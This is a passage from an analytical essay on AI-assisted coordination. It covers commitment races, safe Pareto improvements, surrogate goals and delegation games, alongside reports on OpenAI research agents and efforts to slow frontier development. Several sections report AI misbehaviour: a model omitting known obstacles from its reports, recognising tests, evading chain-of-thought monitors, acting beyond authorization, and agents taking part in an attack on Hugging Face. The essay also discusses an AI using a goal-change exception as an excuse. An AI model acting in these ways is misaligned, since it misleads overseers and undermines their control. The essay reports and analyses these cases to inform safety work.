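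The last two steps may never be complete. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that procurement rules and worries about data privacy could keep the best AI from politicians at key moments, and that access might be limited to the heads of AI companies or a few influential people in one country. Politicians who have access may follow only the advice they find appealing. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials could already get better advice from impartial experts, yet they choose advisers largely for loyalty, personal acquaintance and shared ideology.

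### How far AI research assistants have come

As of December 2026, AI research assistants can do a good deal of work, but people still choose most of the questions and judge the answers. In September, OpenAI announced, based on its own measurements, that it had built an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and hopes it could also do alignment research.

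In its November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents completed without help 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

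Doubling the success rate in seven months is fast progress, and it supports premise 2. But Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could explain some of the gain. A 46 percent success rate per task also implies a low success rate on long projects. If a project consisted of five such tasks and success on each were independent, the agents would complete all five unaided about 2 percent of the time.

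AI agents' judgement seems to lag behind their execution. Some of the researchers quoted by Infobae said that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that people have to review closely. The researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, credited people with every central idea. Some of them said they developed ideas for its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea began to work only after Codex suggested a change. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

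People also make the larger decisions. In September, OpenAI wrote that its staff still set research priorities, choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

OpenAI's figures describe help with building AI, where a researcher can often run the code and see whether it works. Much of the research on multi-agent problems can't be checked this way. No quick test shows whether a new rule for dividing a gas field is fair, and it may take years of disputes to discover that the rule encourages the states to hide their reserves. Such work also depends heavily on choosing the right question and noticing what is missing, and OpenAI's researchers still find their agents weak at both. The rapid improvement should therefore help more with the engineering side of multi-agent research, such as building tools to check whether a rival is keeping a promise,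 than with deciding what the parties ought to promise.

### Capable, but not yet trusted

In late September, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed "within scope and authorization" and with how it reported its work to users. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, nearly two months later. GPT-6.1 had passed the first of the four steps but failed the second, and anyone who had planned around it had to wait for another model.

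A model's release is also weaker evidence that it can be trusted than it may seem. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is OpenAI's account of the new model's abilities and risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

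Failing to report obstacles is a serious fault in an AI research assistant. Suppose it reports that a bargaining procedure always leads to a deal, but doesn't mention that its proof failed for three parties. The omission might not harm two states, but a third that joined the talks later would be relying on a guarantee that doesn't exist. Mowshowitz grants that monitors can catch some attempts at sabotage if they see both the model's reasoning and its actions, but he doubts that OpenAI's precautions would be enough when it mattered most.

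Limited access could also delay help from AI. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios news story, cites reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If they are right, AI that could help with a treaty might exist for months inside a company before any diplomat can use it.

### A coordination problem that has already arrived

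AI companies already face a multi-agent problem in deciding how fast to develop AI. Their situation resembles that of the two laboratories that would each slow down if they could be sure the other would. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

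In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies described the same pressure in a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that society may need the option to gain time, but that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the technical and governance tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

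The heads of the companies soon said much the same. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within hours. At the end of the month, leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

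Agreement in principle did not remove the obstacles to a joint slowdown. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed these as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump. The parties also disagree about who should set the pace and who should pay for it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objected to leaving the industry to police itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, argued that Amodei's rules would impose costs that large laboratories can absorb and small firms can't. The problem is therefore partly one of bargaining, because even laboratories that trusted one another completely would have to divide the burden.

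Coordination between governments has advanced a little. In late September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. In statements quoted by ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, the White House calls it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", while Beijing calls it a dialogue on AI. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to introduce new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. An incident channel can help each side interpret what the other is doing, but it gives neither side a reason to believe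 that the other will slow down.

By the end of November, Amodei had concluded that voluntary measures were not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law for the companies that build the most advanced models. It would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that safety work would be exempt. Amodei also wanted regulators to be able to block models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he did not suggest values for those thresholds.

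Anthropic meanwhile slowed down somewhat on its own, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that it also adopted a trial waiting period of 14 days. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems. Companies can evidently slow down by weeks without an agreement, but Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as experiments, so rivals can't count on them to continue. In early December, Ya Libnan wrote that the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay had produced no new laws and no real enforcement.

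The episode shows that an important coordination problem can arrive before trusted help, though it doesn't show that AI can't help with such problems. The companies have some of the best AI research assistants in the world, but no assistant can make a government want a law. The problem in this episode also affects how long every other problem can wait. In the gas-field example, where the deadline came from the AI itself, the states were 4 months short. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would give them 2 or 3 of those months if it delayed the drilling robots but not the testing of the AI adviser.

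AI research assistants might help build the tools that would let rivals verify a slowdown, but the rivals may need a slowdown to have time to build and trust those tools. People can avoid this circularity only by doing some of the work before the assistants are ready.

### When an early problem can be put right later

Supporters of waiting can reasonably reply that early problems involve weaker AI, so they may do less damage, and that people can use better AI later to repair it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this some support in a footnote, writing that getting the most important challenges right would put people in a position to correct other mistakes over time. They also expect success on one challenge to go with success on others, since a society that uses AI to reason better should make fewer mistakes elsewhere.

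An incident in July 2026 is a modest example of someone noticing a failure while the company responsible could still change course. Many of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reports that its staff's work on safety and alignment, which had been growing all year, grew markedly faster after it responded to the incident.

Whether the reply holds for a multi-agent problem depends on how long the damage would last and who could end it. Suppose the two states adopt a poor interim division of the gas that costs the smaller one $2 million a month. If help arrives 4 months late, the loss is $8 million. Waiting was still a reasonable choice, because the larger state can pay that back and probably will if the agreement includes a date for review.

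But suppose there is also a 5 percent chance that the interim division becomes permanent and the field produces gas for 50 years. The smaller state would then lose 1.2 billion dollars, so that chance adds 60 million dollars to the expected loss, far more than the delay does. The division could become permanent if the larger state spends its extra revenue on a navy and no longer needs to listen, or if one government makes a binding commitment to its share. Both states would then learn from better advice in month 22 that the division was unfair, but the smaller one would have no way to change it.

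The reply is weakest for agreements that depend on the veil of ignorance. As it becomes clearer who will win, the likely winner becomes a little less willing to share each month, and there may be no incident to alert the other side before the offer is gone.

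## Finding early commitments that later help could not undo

In the gas-field example, both governments irrevocably bound their delegates to demand 60 percent, so later advice could not make a deal possible. Clever parties can make the same mistake in a commitment race, because each does better by binding itself early as long as the other doesn't.

### Why clever parties might rush

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that make decisions in a seemingly sensible way, judging their options only by the expected consequences and ignoring how the situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to credible threats, because once a threat exists, giving in has better consequences than resisting. Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies and cowards. When two of them meet, whichever commits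 first can dictate terms to the other.

His example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver sees it happen. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

The advantage of committing first depends on what each party has learned about the other when it chooses, not just on which one acts earlier. If one state binds itself on Monday and its rival does so on Tuesday without having heard the news, the first state has gained nothing by committing earlier. This puts pressure on both to stop thinking early. Together they would be better off if each studied the problem for a year before committing to anything, but a state that does so may learn in that time what its rival has already demanded.

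Kokotajlo imagined two AI systems that think about game theory for a little while and then rewrite themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. They happen to pick different formulas for a fair division, so a request that seems reasonable to one counts as bullying to the other. When they meet many years later, their commitments force them into all-out war, even though neither set out to exploit anyone.

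Kokotajlo gave several reasons why threats and costly fights, which are fairly rare among people today, may not be as rare among AI systems. An AI system could bind itself by altering its own code, whereas few people can bind themselves for life at will. Others may also find its commitments easier to believe. Some systems may be hard to retaliate against, and a system that doesn't expect to meet other powerful parties has little reason to protect its reputation. Kokotajlo described a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asked readers to imagine what would have happened if she could have bound herself to carry out the threat.

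This explains how a race could happen but gives no estimate of how often one would. Kokotajlo presented his claims as strong but weakly held, and he wasn't certain that the problem was a big one. He also wrote that he would not be surprised if solving bargaining turned out to matter more than aligning AI with human values.

### Two demands for 60 percent

A short delay in verification can be enough to leave two AI systems committed to incompatible demands. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of something they both want. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has done the same. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, published the agenda in April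 2026.

In the gas field example, suppose each government either holds out for 60 percent of the field or stays flexible, and they choose at the same time. The table shows the share a government gets, in percent.

| Its own choice | If the other stays flexible | If the other holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out for 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Stay flexible | 50 | 40 |

A government that knew its rival's choice would hold out against a flexible rival and give way to one that was holding out. There are therefore two stable outcomes with one winner each, and each government prefers the one in which it wins.

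If neither government can tell who will give way, the equilibrium in which both behave alike is mixed: each chooses at random, with odds that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its choice. If the other government holds out with probability p, holding out yields 60(1 − p) on average, and staying flexible yields 50(1 − p) + 40p. These are equal when p is 0.2, and each government then expects 48. In 4 percent of cases, both hold out and lose everything.

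That figure assumes that each government judges the other correctly. If each instead thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the other will hold out, then holding out is the better choice given that belief, at 54 against 49. Both therefore hold out, and the field is certain to be lost.

Each government could demand 60 but promise to back down if it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni doubts that this more careful commitment would solve the problem, because a rival that sees the promise can exploit it by making a high demand and waiting.

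In the gas field, a government with a revocable demand backs down to 40 when it meets a true holdout, which gets 60. Suppose that when both demands are revocable, both governments back down and split the gas equally. A true holdout facing a revocable demand would then get only 50 if it made its own demand revocable. These are the same numbers as in the table, with "revocable" in place of "flexible". Each government still gains by being the one that can't back down, so the race continues.

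### Making conflict cheaper while leaving demands alone

The governments would agree in advance to an equal split only if both thought it better than what they'd get otherwise. If each expects the other to give way, each expects to get 60, so an equal split looks to both like a loss of 10. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) start from this difficulty in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. They add that parties have a motive to misreport what they expect, since a government can improve its terms by claiming that it was going to win.

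A safe Pareto improvement avoids the disagreement by changing how parties bargain in a way that leaves none worse off, whatever their original strategies were. Let **p** be the strategies the parties would have used, **f**(**p**) the changed strategies, and u the payoff to a given party. The change is safe if u(**f**(**p**)) ≥ u(**p**) for every party and every **p** that they might have used. An equal split is not safe, because a government that would have won 60 would get only 50. A deal that gives 30 each to two governments that both hold out is safe, because it changes only the outcome in which both would have got nothing.

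Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, introduced the idea for people who leave a game to delegates. Each principal trusts its own delegate's skill and by default would tell it to play as well as it can. The principals can instead coordinate on new instructions, telling the delegates to consider only some of the available strategies and to value the outcomes differently than the principals do. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether some such instructions are sure to leave every principal at least as well off as the default.

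In simulated conflict, the easiest version to picture, the parties bargain as they would have anyway, but if bargaining fails, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. A lottery can replace the simulated war. If one country would have had a 70 percent chance of conquering a disputed province, it gets a 70 percent chance of winning it in the draw. The stronger side keeps its advantage and nobody destroys the province, but both sides have to agree on the odds. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

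A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives its AI so that threats target that goal instead of what the principal values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, the added goal is "meaningless" and serves as a honeypot.

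Suppose a hacker threatens to delete a museum's digital archive unless the museum pays 50. Carrying out the threat would cost the hacker 10 in effort and risk, and the museum pays 30 percent of the time. The hacker therefore expects 15 in ransom minus 7 in costs, or 8. Suppose the museum then hands its negotiations to a delegate that hates the deletion of one worthless file, and pays to save that file exactly as often as the museum paid to save the archive. If deleting the file would cost the hacker only 9, threatening it is worth 8.7, so the hacker switches targets. The museum pays as often as before, but when the delegate refuses, the museum loses only the worthless file.

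The switch depends on how the hacker compares the two threats. Baumann warns in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that in most settings at least one side won't know this comparison exactly. If deleting the file would in fact cost this hacker 11, the archive remains the better target, so the surrogate goal has no effect.

Renegotiation is a more general method. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study it in games where each party submits a computer program that can read the other party's program before it acts. A renegotiation program contains an ordinary bargaining program, called its default, and goes through these steps:

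1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it plays its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that result, it plays its part in the improvement. Otherwise it sticks with what its default would have done.

DiGiovanni's agenda gives an example in which two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 percent share of the successor's values. The other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get its way. With renegotiation, both make the same demands, but when these clash, they each try to seize control without using the device. They still fight, but this is a safe Pareto improvement because it only has to be better than what would have happened otherwise, which here is the device going off.

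### When a softer landing makes parties bolder

These methods can backfire if the parties know about them when they choose their demands. Suppose the two governments agree that if both hold out, they will pump 60 percent of the gas and split it equally, so each gets 30 instead of nothing. If each still holds out 20 percent of the time, both hold out in 4 percent of cases, and the 30 each gets in those cases raises its expected share from 48 to 49.2.

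But holding out is now less dangerous. Against a rival that holds out with probability p, holding out yields 60(1 − p) + 30p, while staying flexible still yields 50(1 − p) + 40p. The two are equal when p is 0.5, and each government then expects only 45, which is less than it would expect with no fallback.

| Each gets if both hold out | Expects if demands stay the same | Chance of holding out once both adjust | Expects once both adjust |
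|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 20% | 48 |
| 30 | 49.2 | 50% | 45 |
| 40 | 49.6 | 100% | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 100% | 50 |

A more generous fallback can do more harm. When the fallback is worth 40, a government loses nothing by holding out, so both always do. Above 40, each government gets only the value of the fallback, which must be more than 48 to leave them better off than they were without one.

A party that expects the fallback to raise its counterpart's demands will refuse to take part, and the improvement will never happen. So the existence of a fallback must not raise either party's demands. DiGiovanni suggests two ways to make that condition precise. A party satisfies participation independence if it makes the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part. The counterpart then has no reason to stay out, since joining leaves its bargaining position no worse than refusing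 would. Foreknowledge independence is stricter, requiring the party to make the same demands it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that the counterpart would not take part.

The gas field example shows why the difference matters. Suppose the governments choose simultaneously, and each decides to hold out half the time because it expects the fallback to apply. Neither adjusts its demand to what the other does, so both satisfy participation independence, but both have become more aggressive. If one had known that the other would stay out of the scheme, it would have stayed flexible, since that yields 45 and holding out yields 30. Foreknowledge independence rules this behaviour out. DiGiovanni says that some researchers consider this condition important but that the precise argument for it is less clear, and he leaves open which of the two conditions to choose.

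Another way to stop demands from rising is to improve every outcome in proportion. Sauerberg and Oesterheld do this for a version of Chicken with the following payoffs.

| What the players choose | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

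Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This halves the gaps between a player's options, so daring is better than swerving in exactly the same cases as before. In the mixed equilibrium of both versions, each player dares one time in six.

The extra value comes from an option the second player would never choose alone, which is to concede, giving the first player 8 and the second nothing. The two can agree to use this option and share the 8. They first bind themselves to a set response for each combination of "dare" and "swerve", and then each writes one of the two words on a slip of paper. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives the second 3, so the first ends up with 5 and the second with 3.

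The gas field has no hidden surplus of this kind, because three of its four outcomes already use all the gas. For such cases, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose a contract with an outside party whose payments depend on the outcome. For example, an insurer could pay each government 2 whenever at least one of them is flexible. If both hold out, they drill anyway, keep 2 each and give the insurer the other 96. Every payoff rises by 2, so each government still holds out 20 percent of the time, but its expected payoff rises to 50. The insurer pays 4 in 96 percent of cases and receives 96 in the other 4 percent, so it breaks even.

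The insurer would lose 4 every time if the governments had secretly agreed to stay flexible. If both governments held out, they would have to keep a promise to give away almost the whole field. The mathematics assumes that the players can make binding joint commitments, an ability that rival states largely lack.

### Getting each party to take part

Even when an improvement would leave everyone better off, each party has to want to take part. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate the problem with two AI assistants trying to schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting. When each assistant thinks the other will probably give way, each insists on its own principal's favourite and nobody meets. Renegotiation could turn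 that failure into a meeting at slot 3.

They prove that, for any default program, a player does at least as well in expectation by wrapping it in a renegotiation program. The proof assumes that players are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. If the two programs don't select the same improvement, the other side responds as it would have responded to the default. If they do, the player gains or doesn't lose.

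The players might still want different improvements. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine a territorial dispute in which one side will accept only a lottery weighted by military strength, while the other insists on even odds. The two sides still fight, but now because they can't agree on how to avoid it. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already identified this as the "SPI selection problem".

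The 2024 paper offers a partial solution. Each program names a set of fallback outcomes it would accept, and can adjust the set to the program it faces. If the two sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap. A player can safely add outcomes that give the other side no more than it would get if the player gave in completely, because offering them doesn't reward the other side for being stubborn. If both players do this, each gets at least as much as it would in the efficient outcome that is worst for it. In the scheduling game, that minimum is 1, which a player gets by giving way and which slot 3 also provides.

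If the possible divisions of the gas run from 40/60 to 60/40, the guaranteed minimum is 40, which is valuable protection for governments that would otherwise have lost the field. But in the earlier table, both governments always hold out once the fallback reaches 40. DiGiovanni acknowledges a related fault in the published procedure, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden. The procedure offers its fallback to any counterpart that uses the same kind of program, so a counterpart has little to lose by bargaining harder. Attaching a condition to the offer seems to fix this, but he had not yet confirmed it formally.

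The guarantee also requires the players to commit independently and to be able to believe each other's commitments completely. It isn't known how well the guarantee holds when one AI system can announce its commitment first and influence the other's. The belief that nobody will punish participation may also be wrong. AI systems have a good reason not to bargain harder against participants if doing so would lose them access to a fallback. But a system might still set its demands by a crude test, such as whether its counterpart uses these methods at all, and bargain harder against everyone who does.

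### How the option could disappear

A hasty commitment can rule out a safe Pareto improvement just because whoever made it didn't think of one. For example, the instruction "accept nothing below 60 percent" lacks the fallback in "hold out for 60 percent, but if the other delegate is also unable to back down, take the agreed fallback of 30". Both instructions are equally tough against a flexible rival. The fallback clause also avoids the weakness of the revocable demand, because a rival that holds out against it gets 30, less than the 40 it would get by giving way.

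However, the clause works only if both delegates have it. If one government carelessly publishes the cruder instruction, neither government can use the fallback. AI systems might themselves advise governments carelessly, and the Center on Long-Term Risk has begun to test current models for this, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026).

Opaque architectures could have a similar effect. Macé and colleagues assume that any strategy an agent commits to is credible to all the others, for instance because they can read its source code. DiGiovanni adds that a party must be able to verify how the other's commitment would have responded to different behaviour. Otherwise it can't tell whether its offer of a fallback has made the other side more demanding. If two governments build their delegates from neural networks that nobody can interpret, publishing the code won't let either government verify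 this. They may not realise they need to inspect the delegates until they have handed the negotiations over to them.

Transparency can also make aggressive commitments more believable and so more attractive, as Macé and colleagues note. And opacity doesn't necessarily rule out safe Pareto improvements. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) looks for ones based on commitments that others can verify afterward, which may be easier than predicting what a program would do. A surrogate goal might also be easier to check than a whole bargaining strategy, though DiGiovanni lists this as a question for research.

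A developer with reasonable worries about alignment might forbid its AI ever to change its goals without human approval. DiGiovanni points out that if a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, however useful one would be in later conflicts. He proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult people, and thinks this would add minimal risk of misalignment.

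That may be too optimistic, because the AI itself would have to judge whether a change counted as a surrogate goal and whether anyone was left to ask. A system inclined to change its values for other reasons could use the permission as an excuse. Developers could reduce this danger, but they would have to specify the permitted change before the emergency.

Surrogate goals also arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. Suppose the museum's director knows that next year a new delegate will care about the worthless file, and that hackers will then threaten the file instead of the archive. She could order the delegate now never to pay, since she doesn't care about the file herself. But hackers who learn of the order will have no reason to threaten the file, so they will go back to threatening the archive. If the delegate had acquired its new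 goal first and then set its own policy on ransoms, it would have had something to lose by refusing to pay.

Even without a formal commitment, early decisions can limit what an aligned AI can later fix. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld's concern about someone who expects to hand their resources to an AI with surrogate goals in 20 years and makes many decisions differently in the meantime as a result. By the time the AI takes over, its principal may already have chosen a more aggressive position for it. If an aligned AI recommended surrogate goals at that stage, the advice would be good but too late to prevent that choice.

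### Would capable AI avoid these mistakes anyway?

DiGiovanni agrees with the optimists that AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default. An AI advanced enough to cause a catastrophe is probably advanced enough to notice that both sides could avoid one. But he doesn't think default use is overwhelmingly likely, and he gives no figure. If the chance were 90 percent, early work that raised it to 91 would prevent a tenth of the remaining failures, which might be worth a lot if those failures were wars between powerful AI systems. The same work would be worth little if the chance were already 99.9 percent.

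The case against relying on the default is that AIs' bargaining skill may lag behind their other abilities. Macé and colleagues note that an AI could be good enough to take over the world without being good at avoiding failed negotiations. Even two extremely capable systems may start from different assumptions and make incompatible demands. In DiGiovanni's experience in early 2026, models were mostly poor at reasoning about these methods, even with a lot of background material. This evidence is anecdotal, and models have improved quickly since then.

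A misaligned AI research assistant might sabotage its work, but it has no clear motive to do so when researching safe Pareto improvements, which are meant to benefit every party, including a misaligned AI. This favours leaving the research to AI. DiGiovanni makes this point himself, though he still wants to watch for sabotage. The AI could also make honest mistakes, which are hard to spot in conceptual arguments.

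Acting on the theory now is also risky, because nobody has settled when parties would want to take part. A company that built today's procedure permanently into its AI might be making the kind of hasty commitment it hoped to prevent. Building in the published procedure's unconditional fallback would have been one such mistake. This is a reason to study the incentive conditions before adopting anything, but the time for study is limited if surrogate goals have to come before other commitments.

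Some people think better decision theory removes the need for early commitments. An agent that follows updateless decision theory acts on the policy it would have chosen before it learned about its present situation, so it doesn't give way merely because a rival committed first. If the best policy from the outset was to refuse to give way to anyone who rushes to commit, the agent refuses, and a rival that foresees this gains nothing by rushing.

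The argument works when the rival foresees the refusal. But a government that expected the other to give way may already have made its demand irrevocable, and a principled refusal then leaves both with no gas. Kokotajlo also argued that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. An agent has an incentive to do it as soon as possible, but must still decide how long to think first. A few years before writing his post, he had resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was glad he hadn't been able to bind himself to anything. DiGiovanni leaves the dispute open, but counts resolving to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment.

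A general rule against early commitments would exclude some mutually beneficial deals. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) notes that some of these deals depend on shared uncertainty about the future, such as a promise to share that two states can make only before they know who will win. DiGiovanni's immediate request to AI companies is narrower than a general rule. He asks them to avoid closing off safe Pareto improvements where that is easy, which is less controversial than asking them to use such methods. But keeping the option open doesn't ensure that anyone will use it before a conflict starts.

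## Checking whether obedient AI delegates would settle disputes or sharpen them

Even if capable and loyal AI arrives in time, and nobody has made a commitment they regret, its principals may use it against one another. Premise 4 of the deferral argument assumes they will use it to cooperate. Economists studied a similar question in the 1980s, with human managers in place of AI delegates.

### Two loyal managers

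John Vickers, in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, in 1987, showed that when a firm has only a few rivals, its owner can sometimes make more profit by telling the manager to pursue profit and something else, such as sales, rather than profit alone.

Suppose two firms sell the same product and choose their output at the same time. If they sell q₁ and q₂ units, each unit sells for 10 − q₁ − q₂ above its cost, so every extra unit from either firm lowers the price by 1.

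If the owners choose output themselves, each does best by subtracting the other's output from 10 and producing half of what remains. Each firm then sells 3.33 units at a profit of 3.33 per unit, making 11.1. If both could hold output to 2.5 units, each would make 12.5.

Now suppose both owners leave the decision to managers, and one tells hers to treat every unit sold as worth 2 more than the profit it brings in. Her manager produces more. The rival manager, who seeks only profit, expects this and produces less. The table shows the profit an owner makes.

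| Her instruction | If the other owner says "maximise profit" | If the other owner adds 2 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 11.1 | 7.1 |
| Add 2 per unit | 12.4 | 8 |

Each owner does better by adding 2, whatever the other does, so both add 2 and each makes 8. Both owners end up worse off, even though their managers obey them perfectly. Letting the owners pick any figure doesn't help, because 2 is the best reply to 2.

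This is worse than the case of the two self-driving cars that jammed the same motorway. Those passengers would have ended up in the jam even if they had driven themselves, but these owners would have made 11.1 each if they had never delegated.

The result depends on each manager knowing the other's instructions before choosing output, and on neither owner being able to change her own manager's instructions in secret. Suppose both managers are about to produce 4 units and one owner secretly tells hers to maximise profit. Her firm produces 3 and earns a profit of 9 instead of 8. If rivals expect this, an aggressive instruction no longer leads them to cut output, and each firm goes back to earning 11.1. AI delegates may meet these conditions better than human managers, since an owner can publish a delegate's code, though she would also have to prove that she is running the published code.

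The effect reverses when firms compete on price with somewhat different products. Suppose production is free and each firm's unit sales equal 10 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. Owners who set prices themselves charge 6.67 and make 44.4 each. If they delegate, each owner does best by telling her manager to value each unit sold at about 0.9 less than its price. The managers then charge 7.27 and the owners make 46.3 each, which is less than the 50 each would make if they fixed prices together.

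Aggression is profitable in the output game because the rival backs off, while restraint is profitable in the price game because a rival that sees a firm raise its price raises its own. Bargaining over the gas field resembles the output game, because the best reply to a government that is sure to hold out is to give way.

Customers would rank these outcomes differently from the owners. The price is 1.33 lower when the managers compete hard on output than when the owners choose for themselves, but customers pay more when delegation softens price competition.

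### Finding out which thing went wrong

In their work on delegation games, Sourbut and colleagues also offer measures that separate control problems from cooperation problems.

They measure the damage as "welfare regret", the best total the parties could have reached minus the total they did reach. In their example, two groups of prehistoric hunters each score 10 if they hunt a mammoth together, 2 if both gather fruit and 1 if they split up. If both gather fruit, each group scores 8 less than it would have by hunting together.

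Suppose each group now has a robot that does the hunting and gathering. If the robots want exactly what their groups want, but each doubts that the other will turn up for the hunt, both gather fruit. They also gather fruit if they coordinate perfectly but have come to prefer fruit to meat. Each group loses 8 either way, but the robots get what they want only in the second case.

Sourbut and colleagues measure alignment by putting a principal's scores and her agent's on a common scale and calculating the distance between them. A principal who scores three outcomes at 0, 5 and 10 is as far as possible from an agent that scores them at 10, 5 and 0.

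Their main theorem gives an upper bound on the principals' regret. If each agent plays well by its own standards, the bound is the sum of three terms, which measure the agents' failure to cooperate, the distance between each agent and its principal, and how unequally the agents weigh the different principals. If all three are zero, the principals lose nothing. Any one of them can be large while the others are zero, so neither perfect cooperation nor perfect alignment is enough on its own to guarantee low regret. In simulated games, the regret sometimes came close to the bound.

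The measures are hard to apply outside a simulation because they require knowing what every party wants and what the best outcome would have been, and real delegates may not have stable scores. The model also assumes that principals take no actions of their own, so it leaves out the decision that caused the harm in the two firms, where the owners deliberately gave their managers goals different from their own. Sourbut and colleagues' measure counts those managers as somewhat misaligned, although they are doing exactly what their owners want.

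### Conflict that no principal would have approved

The owners knew what they were asking for, but Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni's 2022 analysis of conflict between AI systems concentrated on cases in which owners would not know. They call a conflict unendorsed if the principal, on reflection, would not have approved of it when she deployed the AI. They chose that moment because an AI may later change what its principal approves of.

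Their analysis takes the form of a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to show which failures must combine to cause an accident. For intent-aligned systems to end up in unendorsed conflict, two things have to go wrong:

1. An AI lacks some skill it needs to cooperate, or has misunderstood what its principal wants in matters that affect cooperation.
2. The AI doesn't prevent the conflict by consulting its principal.

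The skills include making promises others can believe and revealing private information in a way others can trust. Clifton and colleagues think even a very capable AI might lack them, because some of these tasks are computationally hard and because adopting cooperative technology may be risky while several parties are still competing for position.

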